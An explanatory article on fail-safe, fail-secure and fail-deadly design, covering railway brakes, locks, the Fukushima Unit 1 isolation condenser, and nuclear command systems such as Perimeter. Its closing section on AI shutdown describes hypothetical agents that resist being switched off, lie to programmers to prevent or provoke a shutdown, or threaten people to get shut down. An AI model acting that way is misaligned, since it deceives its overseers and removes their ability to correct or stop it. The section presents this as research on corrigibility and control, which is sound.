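# Fail-safe, fail-secure, fail-operational and fail-deadly: how systems are designed to fail

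## What the terms mean, and how they conflicted at Fukushima

Fail-safe, fail-secure, fail-operational and fail-deadly describe what a system is designed to do when part of it stops working. A train with a burst brake hose stops, a vault that loses power stays shut, and an airliner that loses one of three navigation computers flies on with the other two. The terms are used for railways, locks, cars, reactors and nuclear weapons, and now also in debates about how to switch off an AI system or what it should do when it has no clear instruction.

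Each of these designs reflects engineers' judgment about which condition is safe in the face of a particular danger, and the same condition can be the wrong one in a different danger. For example, at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011, a circuit designed to contain steam leaks closed valves on a reactor that had no such leak and badly needed cooling.

### Faults, failures and safe states

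A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a cracked hose or a flat battery. A failure is the loss of intended behaviour that a fault can cause. Not every fault causes a failure. For example, a car with two separate brake circuits still stops when one leaks.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, where risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. "Unreasonable" implies a threshold, so a safe state may still carry some danger. Whether a state is safe also depends on the system's surroundings. A car that has pulled over after a breakdown is in a safe state only if other drivers can see it and steer round it.

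Every system also has a default, which is what it does when no valid instruction, permission or signal arrives. Much fail-safe design makes a fault have the same effect as a missing signal, so that the default takes over automatically.

A fail-safe system responds to a specified fault by giving up its function and moving to a safe state. For a train, the safe state is standing still, and the air brake is designed to stop the train if the brake pipe loses pressure. A compressor on the locomotive pumps air into this pipe, which runs the length of the train, and each car stores some of the air in its own reservoir. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe holds. To slow down, the driver lets air out of the pipe. When the pressure drops, a valve on each car lets air flow from the reservoir to the brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. A burst hose also lets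 air out of the pipe and applies the brakes. If a coupling parts and tears the pipe in two, both halves of the train brake. Nobody has to notice the fault or send a command, which might not get through a broken pipe.

However, the braking force comes from the reservoir, so a car left standing until its reservoir leaks empty has no air brake. Stopping is also not always safe, for example if the train is on fire in a tunnel.

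A dead man's switch works in a similar way, with a person's hand in place of the air pressure. It acts when its operator stops giving a signal. On some airport baggage carts, the traveller has to hold down a lever to keep the brake off, and letting go stops the cart. The same kind of switch can also start something when the operator lets go.

### When safety and security call for opposite defaults

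When the power goes out, an electric lock that needs current to hold the door shut releases it, while one that needs current to draw back the bolt leaves the door locked. If the power fails because the building is on fire, the people inside and the firefighters outside need the door to open. The owner of whatever is behind the door would like it to stay shut, because the alarm no longer works and there are many strangers in the street.

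Locksmiths call a lock that releases on a fault fail-safe, because they are thinking of people's safety. A lock that stays locked on a fault, denying access or passage, is fail-secure or fail-closed. The opposite of fail-closed is fail-open. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction between safety and security in its glossary entry *fail safe*. Failing safe prevents damage to property and life, but the failure "still might cause a security compromise". Many doors can provide both safety and security because escape and entry happen on different sides, so a mechanical handle on the inside can let people out while the bolt keeps others from coming in. When a system has only one valve or switch, its designer has to choose between the two.

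Computer security uses "fail-safe" for what door locks call fail-secure. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers, including "fail-safe defaults", which means that users get no access unless they have been given permission. Their main argument was that a programmer's error in a mechanism that grants permission will tend to refuse somebody who ought to get in, and that person will complain. If the mechanism instead lists whom to exclude, an error will tend to let somebody in, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. Saltzer and Schroeder called refusal safe because they were concerned with unauthorised access, but refusal can also be dangerous, for example when a hospital doctor cannot open a patient's record in an emergency.

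### Four questions, and a car with two steering motors

Engineers have used even the core terms inconsistently. When Stolte and colleagues surveyed the literature on cars, they found that some writers used "fail-operational" for a system that carries on as normal after a fault, while others used it for one that only keeps going long enough for the car to stop. Outside the car industry, they found "fail-safe" applied to systems "designed not to fail", nearly the reverse of its usual meaning. They proposed classifying systems by whether there is a fault, whether the system is in a safe state, whether it still provides its function and, if so, whether it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should.

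| Label | Fault? | Safe state? | Function provided? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | none |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | either | any |

In their notation, *f* is the combination of faults present, and *o(f)* equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. When *o(f)* is 1, comparing the available performance with the nominal performance distinguishes fail-operational from fail-degraded.

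Their worked example is steer-by-wire, in which electric motors turn the wheels and no steering column connects the wheels to the driver. Two motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack. Suppose the specification requires 10 units of torque (the numbers here are invented), and motor A develops a fault and shuts itself off, so that it pushes neither way. If motor B alone can supply 10 units, the car steers as well as before and the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 6, but that is enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. In both cases motor A itself is fail-safe, because it shuts off into a harmless state.

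If motor B supplies only 2 units, too few to hold the car on the road, the steering is fail-unsafe. Motor A still switches itself off as before, but whether a part can do that safely depends on the parts that remain. On a strict reading of the definition, motor A is therefore no longer fail-safe either.

A label such as "fail-safe" holds only for a stated fault and a stated level of the system. Stolte and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise considers a component in a nuclear plant fail-safe only for a given kind of failure in a given situation. To call a whole system fail-safe without qualification, an engineer would have to know how it behaves under every combination of faults, and twenty separate faults make more than a million combinations. Car makers therefore often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, so what they promise doesn't cover two faults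 together.

Fail-unsafe describes a defect in which the designers did not plan for a particular combination of faults, or planned for it badly. Fail-deadly is a term from nuclear strategy for a system deliberately designed so that losing command or contact leads towards an attack, to deter an enemy.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. Stopping is enough to make a train safe, but a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay long after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it will eventually melt. To reach a safe state, a reactor therefore also needs cooling that is fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded.

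The earthquake had cut the station off from the grid, and diesel generators took over. At Unit 1, the oldest reactor on the site, a device called the isolation condenser started automatically at 14:52. It needs no pump. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back into the reactor, while the water in the tank slowly boils off into the air. According to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), the condenser could run for about eight hours without alternating current or water from outside.

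Unit 1 had two of these condensers, A and B. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, each had four valves driven by electric motors. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor, and valves 2 and 3 were outside it. In standby, every valve was open except valve 3, and opening it started the cooling. The inner valves ran on alternating current from the generators, and the outer ones ran on direct current from batteries.

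The condensers cooled the reactor faster than the 55 °C an hour the operating manual allowed, and at 15:03 the operators stopped both condensers. Some of them later told a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, that they had been checking for leaks. From then on they used only condenser A, opening and shutting valve 3A three times to control the pressure. They last shut it at 15:34. About three minutes later, the tsunami flooded the buildings of Unit 1, and the generators and batteries failed.

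### Why a dead circuit counted as a broken pipe

The condenser's pipes carry reactor steam out of the containment. If one of them broke, radioactive steam would escape and the reactor would lose water, so the designers wanted the valves to shut at once. The system detects a break by measuring the flow at a bend in the pipe, where fluid presses harder on the outside of the curve than on the inside. The pressure difference grows with the flow, so a very large difference means that steam is rushing out through a break.

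The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by the regulator that Japan set up after the disaster, describes how the detection circuit signals a break. In normal operation a direct current flows through the circuit continuously, and a break is signalled when the current stops. The air brake works on the same principle. A cut wire or a blown fuse in the detector also stops the current and closes the valves, so it cannot leave a real break unreported. The drawback is that the valves also close when the detector loses power. If that happens in one condenser's detection circuit, all four of its valves receive the order to close.

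This is a sensible default against a broken pipe. A false alarm shuts off one means of cooling, but the plant normally has others. On 11 March, the water that disabled the detector had also disabled the other cooling systems. The designers had judged "closed" to be the safe position against a leak of radioactive steam, assuming the rest of the plant was working. Nobody had planned for the other systems to fail too. Japan's 1977 guideline called for cooling through a power loss of "short time", which regulators took to mean 30 minutes or less. TEPCO, the plant's operator, told the Science Council of Japan that it had never supposed that all alternating and direct current could fail together. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in these conditions. In the terms of the taxonomy, closing the valves when the detector failed was fail-safe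 only if the rest of the plant was working, so it was fail-unsafe once the other cooling was lost.

The valves also differed from the air brake in their source of power. A railway car carries its own supply of air, but the condenser's valves needed electricity for up to 15 or 20 seconds to move to their supposedly safe position. They could close only if the detector lost power while the motors still had it. The Diet commission thought this impossible because the generators charge the batteries, so direct current should outlast alternating current. The Nuclear Regulation Authority answered that the equipment was in different rooms on different floors, so water could reach the panel that fed the detectors while other panels still worked, whatever the state of the generators.

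### Which valves closed, and who closed them

Judging by the valve positions, the fail-safe mechanism does not fully explain the loss of cooling at Unit 1. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reconstructed those positions from site inspections and from a recorder that took readings every minute until 15:36:59.

| Valves | Power for the motor | At the last reading | After the power failed |
|---|---|---|---|
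| 3A and 3B | batteries | shut; operators had closed them at 15:34 and 15:03 | shut |
| 2A and 2B | batteries | open | shut, on the automatic signal |
| 1B and 4B | generators | probably open, motors already dead | probably still open |
| 1A and 4A | generators | open | unknown |

The government's Investigation Committee had earlier concluded, in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, that the automatic signal fully or almost fully closed every valve the operators had left open. For 1B and 4B, the regulator's version is better supported, because TEPCO released the minute-by-minute data only in 2013, after the committee had finished. It is still unclear how far 1A and 4A closed. TEPCO believed that they had not closed completely, and some physical evidence supports this. In October 2011 the tank of condenser A was at 65 per cent, against a normal level of about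 80, and the regulator estimated that hardly any of the missing water had boiled off before the tsunami, so some steam probably got through the valves later.

Both condensers were already off when the water came, because the operators had shut valves 3A and 3B as part of normal control. They had every reason to expect to be able to reopen 3A a few minutes later. The automatic signal added a second barrier by closing 2A and 2B, and perhaps a third by closing valves inside the containment, where nobody could reach them.

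The operators knew none of this because the indicator lamps had also gone dark. Whether the valves had closed depended on the order in which the power supplies had failed, and nobody in the control room could know that order. TEPCO told the Science Council of Japan that it had not trained the staff for a total loss of power, and that in routine tests they worked the valves one at a time, so no steam ever passed through the condenser.

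At about 18:18 some battery power came back and two lamps lit up, showing that valves 2A and 3A were shut. An operator opened both, and steam appeared outside but then stopped. According to TEPCO, this raised the suspicion that the isolation signal had closed the inner valves, and at 18:25 the operator shut 3A again. The Diet commission instead attributed the weak response to hydrogen from the damaged core clogging the condenser's tubes. Condenser B may have been the better option. Its inner valves were probably open, and according to an Atomic Energy Society of Japan analysis reported by the Science Council of Japan, a portable battery might have been enough to open the two outer valves.

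Meanwhile, the staff directing the emergency from another building believed that the condenser was working. At about 23:50, some eight hours after the tsunami, the site director realised that it was not. Fire engines began pumping water into the reactor at four the next morning, and that afternoon a hydrogen explosion blew the reactor building apart.

### Would leaving the valves alone have been better?

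Units 2 to 6 had a different cooling system, with a pump that ran on the reactor's own steam. Unlike the valves at Unit 1, its valves stayed where they were when power was lost, which engineers call fail-as-is. The Science Council of Japan argues that fail-as-is valves at Unit 1 would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown.

The Council's own appendix makes this argument doubtful. A valve that fails as-is stays in its current position, and valve 3A had been shut since 15:34, so the condenser would have stayed off. The rule would have helped at 18:18, when the operator would have had only one valve to open and no reason to suspect the others, but by then the reactor had gone without cooling for two and three-quarter hours. The Council's argument would be right if the tsunami had come a few minutes earlier, while 3A was open.

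At Unit 2, the timing helped. The steam-driven pump had stopped automatically at 15:28 because the reactor had plenty of water. An operator restarted it at 15:39, so the valves were open when the power failed at 15:41. The pump ran for about 70 hours with nobody able to control it, and the staff did not establish that it was running until 02:55 on 12 March. The restart delayed the meltdown by three days but did not prevent it. The reactor melted on the evening of 14 March, after the pump failed and the staff struggled to vent the containment and get other water in.

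## Nuclear forces: bombers that turn back, and the Perimeter system

A nuclear force can fail by attacking without an order or by not attacking when its government has ordered a strike. In 1958 the US Air Force adopted a default for its bombers that guarded against an unordered attack. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill everyone who could order retaliation.

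### Bombers that needed a "go" word

Bombers waiting on a runway are easy to destroy, so they have to leave within minutes of an attack warning. But a warning radar can report missiles that do not exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in March 1958, proposed a solution called "Fail Safe". The crews would take off on warning and fly towards their targets. At a set point on the route they would turn for home unless they had received a "go" word. As with a train's air brake, a missing signal had the same effect as an order to stop, so a bomber with a dead radio would turn back. The chief of staff contrasted this with missiles, which nobody could recall. He had already told the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, to launch its alert force automatically under this procedure in an emergency.

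In tests, 95 per cent of the aircraft received the word, so in a real war five bombers in every hundred would have turned back by mistake. The Air Force accepted this failure rate and expected better radios to reduce it, but an enemy would also try to destroy the transmitters and the people who used them. The default prevented an accidental attack, but it also gave the enemy a reason to target the American command, because all hundred bombers would go home if nobody survived to send the word.

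### Was there no risk?

The chief of staff wrote that the bombers could take off on a false alarm "without the slightest risk". This was roughly true for one kind of fault, a message that failed to arrive.

In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons. Its delegate, Arkady Sobolev, asked what would happen if Soviet bombers took off in reply. Each side would see the other's aircraft approaching and conclude that a real attack had begun. A Soviet radar operator could not know where the American crews meant to turn round. The complaint was also propaganda, and the Soviet half of the scenario was hypothetical. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Still, the safety of the American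 plan depended on how others reacted to it, and it relied on Soviet commanders staying calm.

Turning back by default also depended on the crew. Burr (2010), of the National Security Archive, cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic lock stopped the crew from arming and dropping the bombs. The default also could not help if somebody sent the "go" word in error, as happens in the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*.

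Armed bombers can also crash. In late 1958, when the Air Force first tested keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the flights confined to one base. He feared that a crash might set off the conventional explosives in a bomb and scatter radioactive material. This airborne alert was separate from the programme in the memorandum, and it exposed aircraft to accidents for far longer. It ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris both times.

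The ability to respond in stages was nevertheless useful. Borning (1987) describes a false alarm in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip, in which displays showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii, while three senior officers discussed whether the attack was real. None of these steps committed the United States to an attack, but Soviet observers could have misread them.

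### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers first worked on preventing unauthorised launches. "Then the next question was how to guarantee that they would be launched", General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff officer, told the American researcher John Hines. His interview is one of many with Soviet officers and officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Nearly all of the Soviet interviewees believed that the United States was preparing to strike first (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Soviet control was also highly centralised. According to Podvig, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime until the top leadership had sent a preliminary command.

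Perimeter was meant to get a launch order through even if that leadership was dead. No government has published its procedures. The fullest outlines come from Podvig and from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited. Put together, they give this order of events:

1. In a crisis, the leadership sends the preliminary command. This connects the launch network and authorises a reserve command post to act later on its own, under certain conditions. It is not an order to launch.
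2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The equipment confirms that contact with the leadership and with the General Staff's central command post has been lost.
4. Officers in the reserve post, in a protected bunker, may now order a launch with their own codes.
5. If they do, command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their local crews.

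The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, but at first saw nothing unusual. Blair (1993) interviewed Russians who had designed and run the system, and explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* how the two launches were connected. A radio station near Moscow had sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a large missile there, which launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka.

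Russia's defence ministry says Perimeter was introduced in 1986, according to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was still on duty.

### Did anyone build a fully automatic version?

The 1984 test showed that a rocket could relay an order, but not whether a person had to give the order first. The five Soviet witnesses disagree on that point. Four of them spoke to Hines, and the fifth, Valery Yarynich, was the main source for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), an article in Wired.

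| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | An automatic system was in place in 1992. Sensors would launch the command rockets with nobody pressing a button, but only if leaders had switched the system on in a crisis. |
| Vitalii Kataev | former official in the Communist Party's defence department | Leaders could release a block in a crisis, after which sensors would launch the command rockets. |
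| Viktor Surikov | missile engineer and institute director | He and his staff designed the sensor trigger, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it. |
| Andrian Danilevich | former General Staff officer | The command rockets existed. The General Staff considered automatic launch and rejected it because it could start a war by accident. |
| Valery Yarynich | former colonel, Strategic Rocket Forces | Officers in the bunker would make the final decision. |

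Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. According to Surikov, the chief of staff rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". The trigger was Surikov's own invention, so he had little reason to make up its rejection. Kataev's account is weaker evidence for an automatic system than it seems. When Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, Kataev said they definitely were by the early 1980s, but he may have meant only the command rockets.

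Documents also support Surikov and Danilevich. According to Podvig, Soviet papers from the 1980s discuss switching on an automatic mode in a period of threat and telling the adversary about it, but they also show that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. The 2001 chapter describes an early plan in which a leader would start a countdown at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived in time. The planners dropped the plan because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun.

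Soviet engineers therefore probably designed an automatic trigger that nobody put into service. However, the published accounts rest on few sources, and the 2001 chapter draws heavily on Blair and Yarynich. Podvig acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have. This evidence does not establish what Russia operates today. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter now uses artificial intelligence software.

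### How far "fail-deadly" fits

Blair used the term "fail deadly" for the message the General Staff would send to activate the system. The term would have suited the abandoned countdown, a dead man's switch that would have launched the missiles unless the leader sent a signal to hold back the attack.

On the semi-automatic account, losing contact with Moscow is not enough to launch the missiles. In peacetime the system is off, and a cut cable in Moscow has no effect. In a crisis, the sensors must also detect nuclear explosions, and even then the missiles launch only if the officers in the bunker act. Yarynich told Thompson that he could not say whether he would press the button. Losing contact contributes to an attack only by removing the officers' need for an order from above.

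The United States had a similar arrangement that used less machinery. According to Blair, American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This addressed the weakness in the "go" word by letting more people send it.

In Britain, the prime minister decides in advance how the country's missile submarines should respond if an attack destroys the government. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, and officials destroy them unopened when that prime minister leaves office. A submarine's captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The reported options include striking back, holding fire, leaving the choice to the captain and placing the submarine under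 an ally's command. Silence from the government may therefore lead to an attack or to no action. An enemy cannot know which, and British deterrence relies partly on that uncertainty.

### The case for assured retaliation

An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation by killing the few people who can order it gains much less if others can still give the order. Retaliation does not have to be large to deter. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

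Supporters of Perimeter also argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and that radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. Without Perimeter, a leader who expects to die in the attack has to decide within those minutes or perhaps not at all. With Perimeter, the leader can activate the system and wait. If the alarm is false, no missiles leave because there are no nuclear explosions for the system to detect. In 1983, for example, sunlight reflected into a satellite's sensor caused a Soviet false alarm, but it could not have shaken the ground as a nuclear explosion does.

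There is little evidence that Soviet leaders behaved this way. Korobushin said in the same interview that the Soviet Union had spent billions of roubles preparing to launch before American warheads landed, and that Moscow could get a decision to every launch site in 13 seconds. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted that their forces could survive an attack. Podvig, however, describes a strategy of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Perimeter gave leaders the option of waiting, but nobody has shown that any leader relied on it in a crisis.

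Danilevich thought there was a safer way to get the same assurance. He favoured mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could not find, and several command centres able to send the order. More weapons and commanders would then survive, and nobody would have to rely on sensors to tell whether a war had begun.

### False triggers and a secret threat

In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Barrett worked out how Perimeter could start a war by mistake. He used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A mistaken launch is at an "and" junction, where every cause must occur. Russian leaders must believe they are in a crisis and activate a working system, the sensors must detect what looks like a nuclear explosion near Moscow, contact must fail at about the same time, and the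 operator must let the launch go ahead. The apparent explosion is at an "or" junction, where one cause is enough, so either a meteorite or a terrorist's bomb could produce it.

A long list of conditions that must all be met is less reassuring than it looks, because their individual probabilities can be multiplied only if the conditions are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis the chance of an apparent explosion near Moscow is one in a thousand, and the chance of a communications failure at that moment is also one in a thousand. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But a real explosion can also cut the cables, and then the chance of both is close to one in a thousand.

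In Barrett's own scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Moscow during a standoff with the West. The blast trips the sensors and breaks the links to headquarters. An officer in the bunker feels the shock and sees that every condition has been met, but does not know that the terrorists have also bombed Washington.

Meteorites are a much smaller worry. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the globe, one would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years, and it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a loss of contact. An attack by a third country is more serious, because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications. The sensors can register such an attack but cannot identify the attacker.

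The last safeguard is the operator, who according to Barrett would have little information beyond the system's own indications. But Barrett also reports Blair's argument that Perimeter could be less dangerous than a policy of launching on warning, which allows a launch without any explosion. The argument holds only if leaders who have Perimeter wait instead of launching on warning, and leave it switched off in quiet times.

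Another objection, familiar from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, is that a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair did not describe it in an American newspaper until two years after the Soviet state had collapsed. Barrett replies that the most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who would agree to wait only if they believed retaliation was certain. Yarynich likewise told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side, but he wondered whether publicity could make it deter others too. The Soviet proposal to notify the adversary when the automatic mode was switched on suggests that some planners also saw the problem.

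### Proposals to use AI, and promises of human control

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand". They warned that new Russian weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, might leave a president too little time to detect an attack and respond. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to responses chosen in advance.

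This would be a different design from the semi-automatic Perimeter, whose operators wait for nuclear explosions and then decide. A system built to save minutes would have to rely more on early warning, where the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 arose. It would also have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from. American missile submarines at sea can already strike back after an attack on the mainland, so it is not clear that those minutes are worth the danger. Luke O'Brien, replying on the same website, wrote that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, also rejected the idea. He supported the technology almost everywhere else in the armed forces, but not in nuclear command and control.

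In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, publicly used Perimeter as a threat. During an online quarrel with President Trump, he reminded Trump how dangerous the system, also known as the "Dead Hand", could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to be moved. Medvedev revealed nothing about how Perimeter works, so his remark does not help settle whether it can launch on its own.

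In December 2024 the United States wrote into its annual defence law a policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. Its agreement with China is less firm. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, each government published its own summary, and both summaries recorded agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents signed no joint text and set up no way to check compliance.

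Such a promise would rule out the trigger Surikov designed. It would allow the British letters, in which a human may have made the decision years earlier. It would also allow the semi-automatic Perimeter, in which a human decides within minutes, with little information beyond the sensor data.

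## Switching off an AI system

Engineers and lawmakers often treat "off" as an AI system's safe state because a system that does nothing usually seems harmless, unlike a nuclear force, which may fail its government by doing nothing. When switched off, a chatbot can't give bad advice, and an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, can't delete files.

Switching off an AI system works only if the system does not resist and stopping it does little harm. An ordinary program cannot resist its operator, but a capable agent may have both the means and a reason to. The harm depends on what people were using the system for. A hospital that switches off an AI system still has patients to treat, just as the reactors at Fukushima still needed cooling after they shut down.

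### The shutdown problem

An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a designer would have to achieve. The agent must shut down when its programmers press a button, and it must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds must obey the button too, and otherwise it should get on with its task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later gave a shorter version of this shutdown problem: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial,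 because an object that does nothing would meet the others.

Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button backfires if the reward is the wrong size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the task is worth 100 to the agent and that there is an even chance of a press. By lying to its programmers, the agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but its work suffers and the finished task is worth only 95. If the reward for shutting down is 20, the agent averages 60 by being honest and 87.5 by lying to prevent the press. If the reward is 200, it averages 150 by being honest and 189.5 by lying to bring on the press. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

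If shutting down earns exactly 100, the agent gains nothing from either lie. But it is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it also has no reason to repair a broken button, which Soares and colleagues wanted it to do. They found no design that met all their requirements. They also assumed that the programmers could already specify a safe shutdown, and admitted in a footnote that this was unrealistic.

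### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent is unsure what its user wants. A robot is considering an action but does not know whether the human it works for would welcome it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

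Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking yields −5 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5. Deferring is the robot's best move, and it has no reason to disable the switch. The gain comes from what her decision reveals about the action's value. If lightning tripped the switch just as often, but regardless of that value, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

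The human may also make mistakes. If she blocks the good action and allows the bad one at the same error rate *e*, the good action yields 10(1 − *e*) and the bad one −20*e*. The average is 5 − 15*e*, which is negative when *e* exceeds one third, so the robot then does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a model in which people err less often when more is at stake. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to her if she might err. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

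*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot working for a fallible human stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about her wishes. Standard neural networks give a single best prediction and do not explicitly model this uncertainty.

### When stopping has a cost

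Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0 "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct because only differences in value matter, but it's then easy to forget to count any harm from stopping in the value of acting. The table instead shows the harm from stopping separately, with the same action worth +10 or −20.

| Cost of stopping | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who is right half the time |
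|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | −5 | −8 | 1 | −6.5 |
| 25 | −5 | −25 | −5 | −15 |

If stopping carries a penalty of 8, deferring to a reliable human is still the best move, but it is worth only 1. If the penalty is 25, even the bad action is better than stopping, so the human would never press the switch. Deferring is then worth no more than acting without asking, even though the switch works perfectly and the robot would obey it.

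The penalty for stopping also changes what the robot does when the human is unreliable. If she is right only half the time and stopping carries no penalty, the robot switches itself off. If the penalty is 8, its best move is to act without asking her. An agent built on this model could therefore be less likely to accept a stop when the penalty is high, so the two conditions for treating off as safe are not independent.

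### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Some researchers propose giving an AI agent the goal of being shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off and whose second goal, if it fails at the first, is to do useful work. The designers make the switch hard to reach, so that a weak agent works on its task but one more capable than they expected reaches the switch and turns itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a set pressure. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) also discusses offering the agent shutdown as a reward for finishing a task.

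An agent that seeks shutdown might use harmful means to get it, a danger Soares and colleagues saw in setting the reward for shutdown too high. It might threaten people until they switch it off, or first build other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the worry about manipulation. Conitzer proposes making the harmless route the quickest. The agent would sit inside a deliberately weak enclosure, surrounded by a strong one, with the off switch between them. Any dangerous ability should get the agent through the inner wall to the switch. For example, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, so that an agent that gained free access to the internet could reach its goal at once.

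Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, but acknowledges that it assumes a lot. The designers must foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities must grow gradually enough from one system to the next that some agent trips the valve while it is still safe. The agent must pursue the goal it was given. The people in charge must also stop building stronger systems once an agent has shut itself down. The last assumption looks the weakest, because a company that has lost a useful system could switch it back on behind a stronger barrier.

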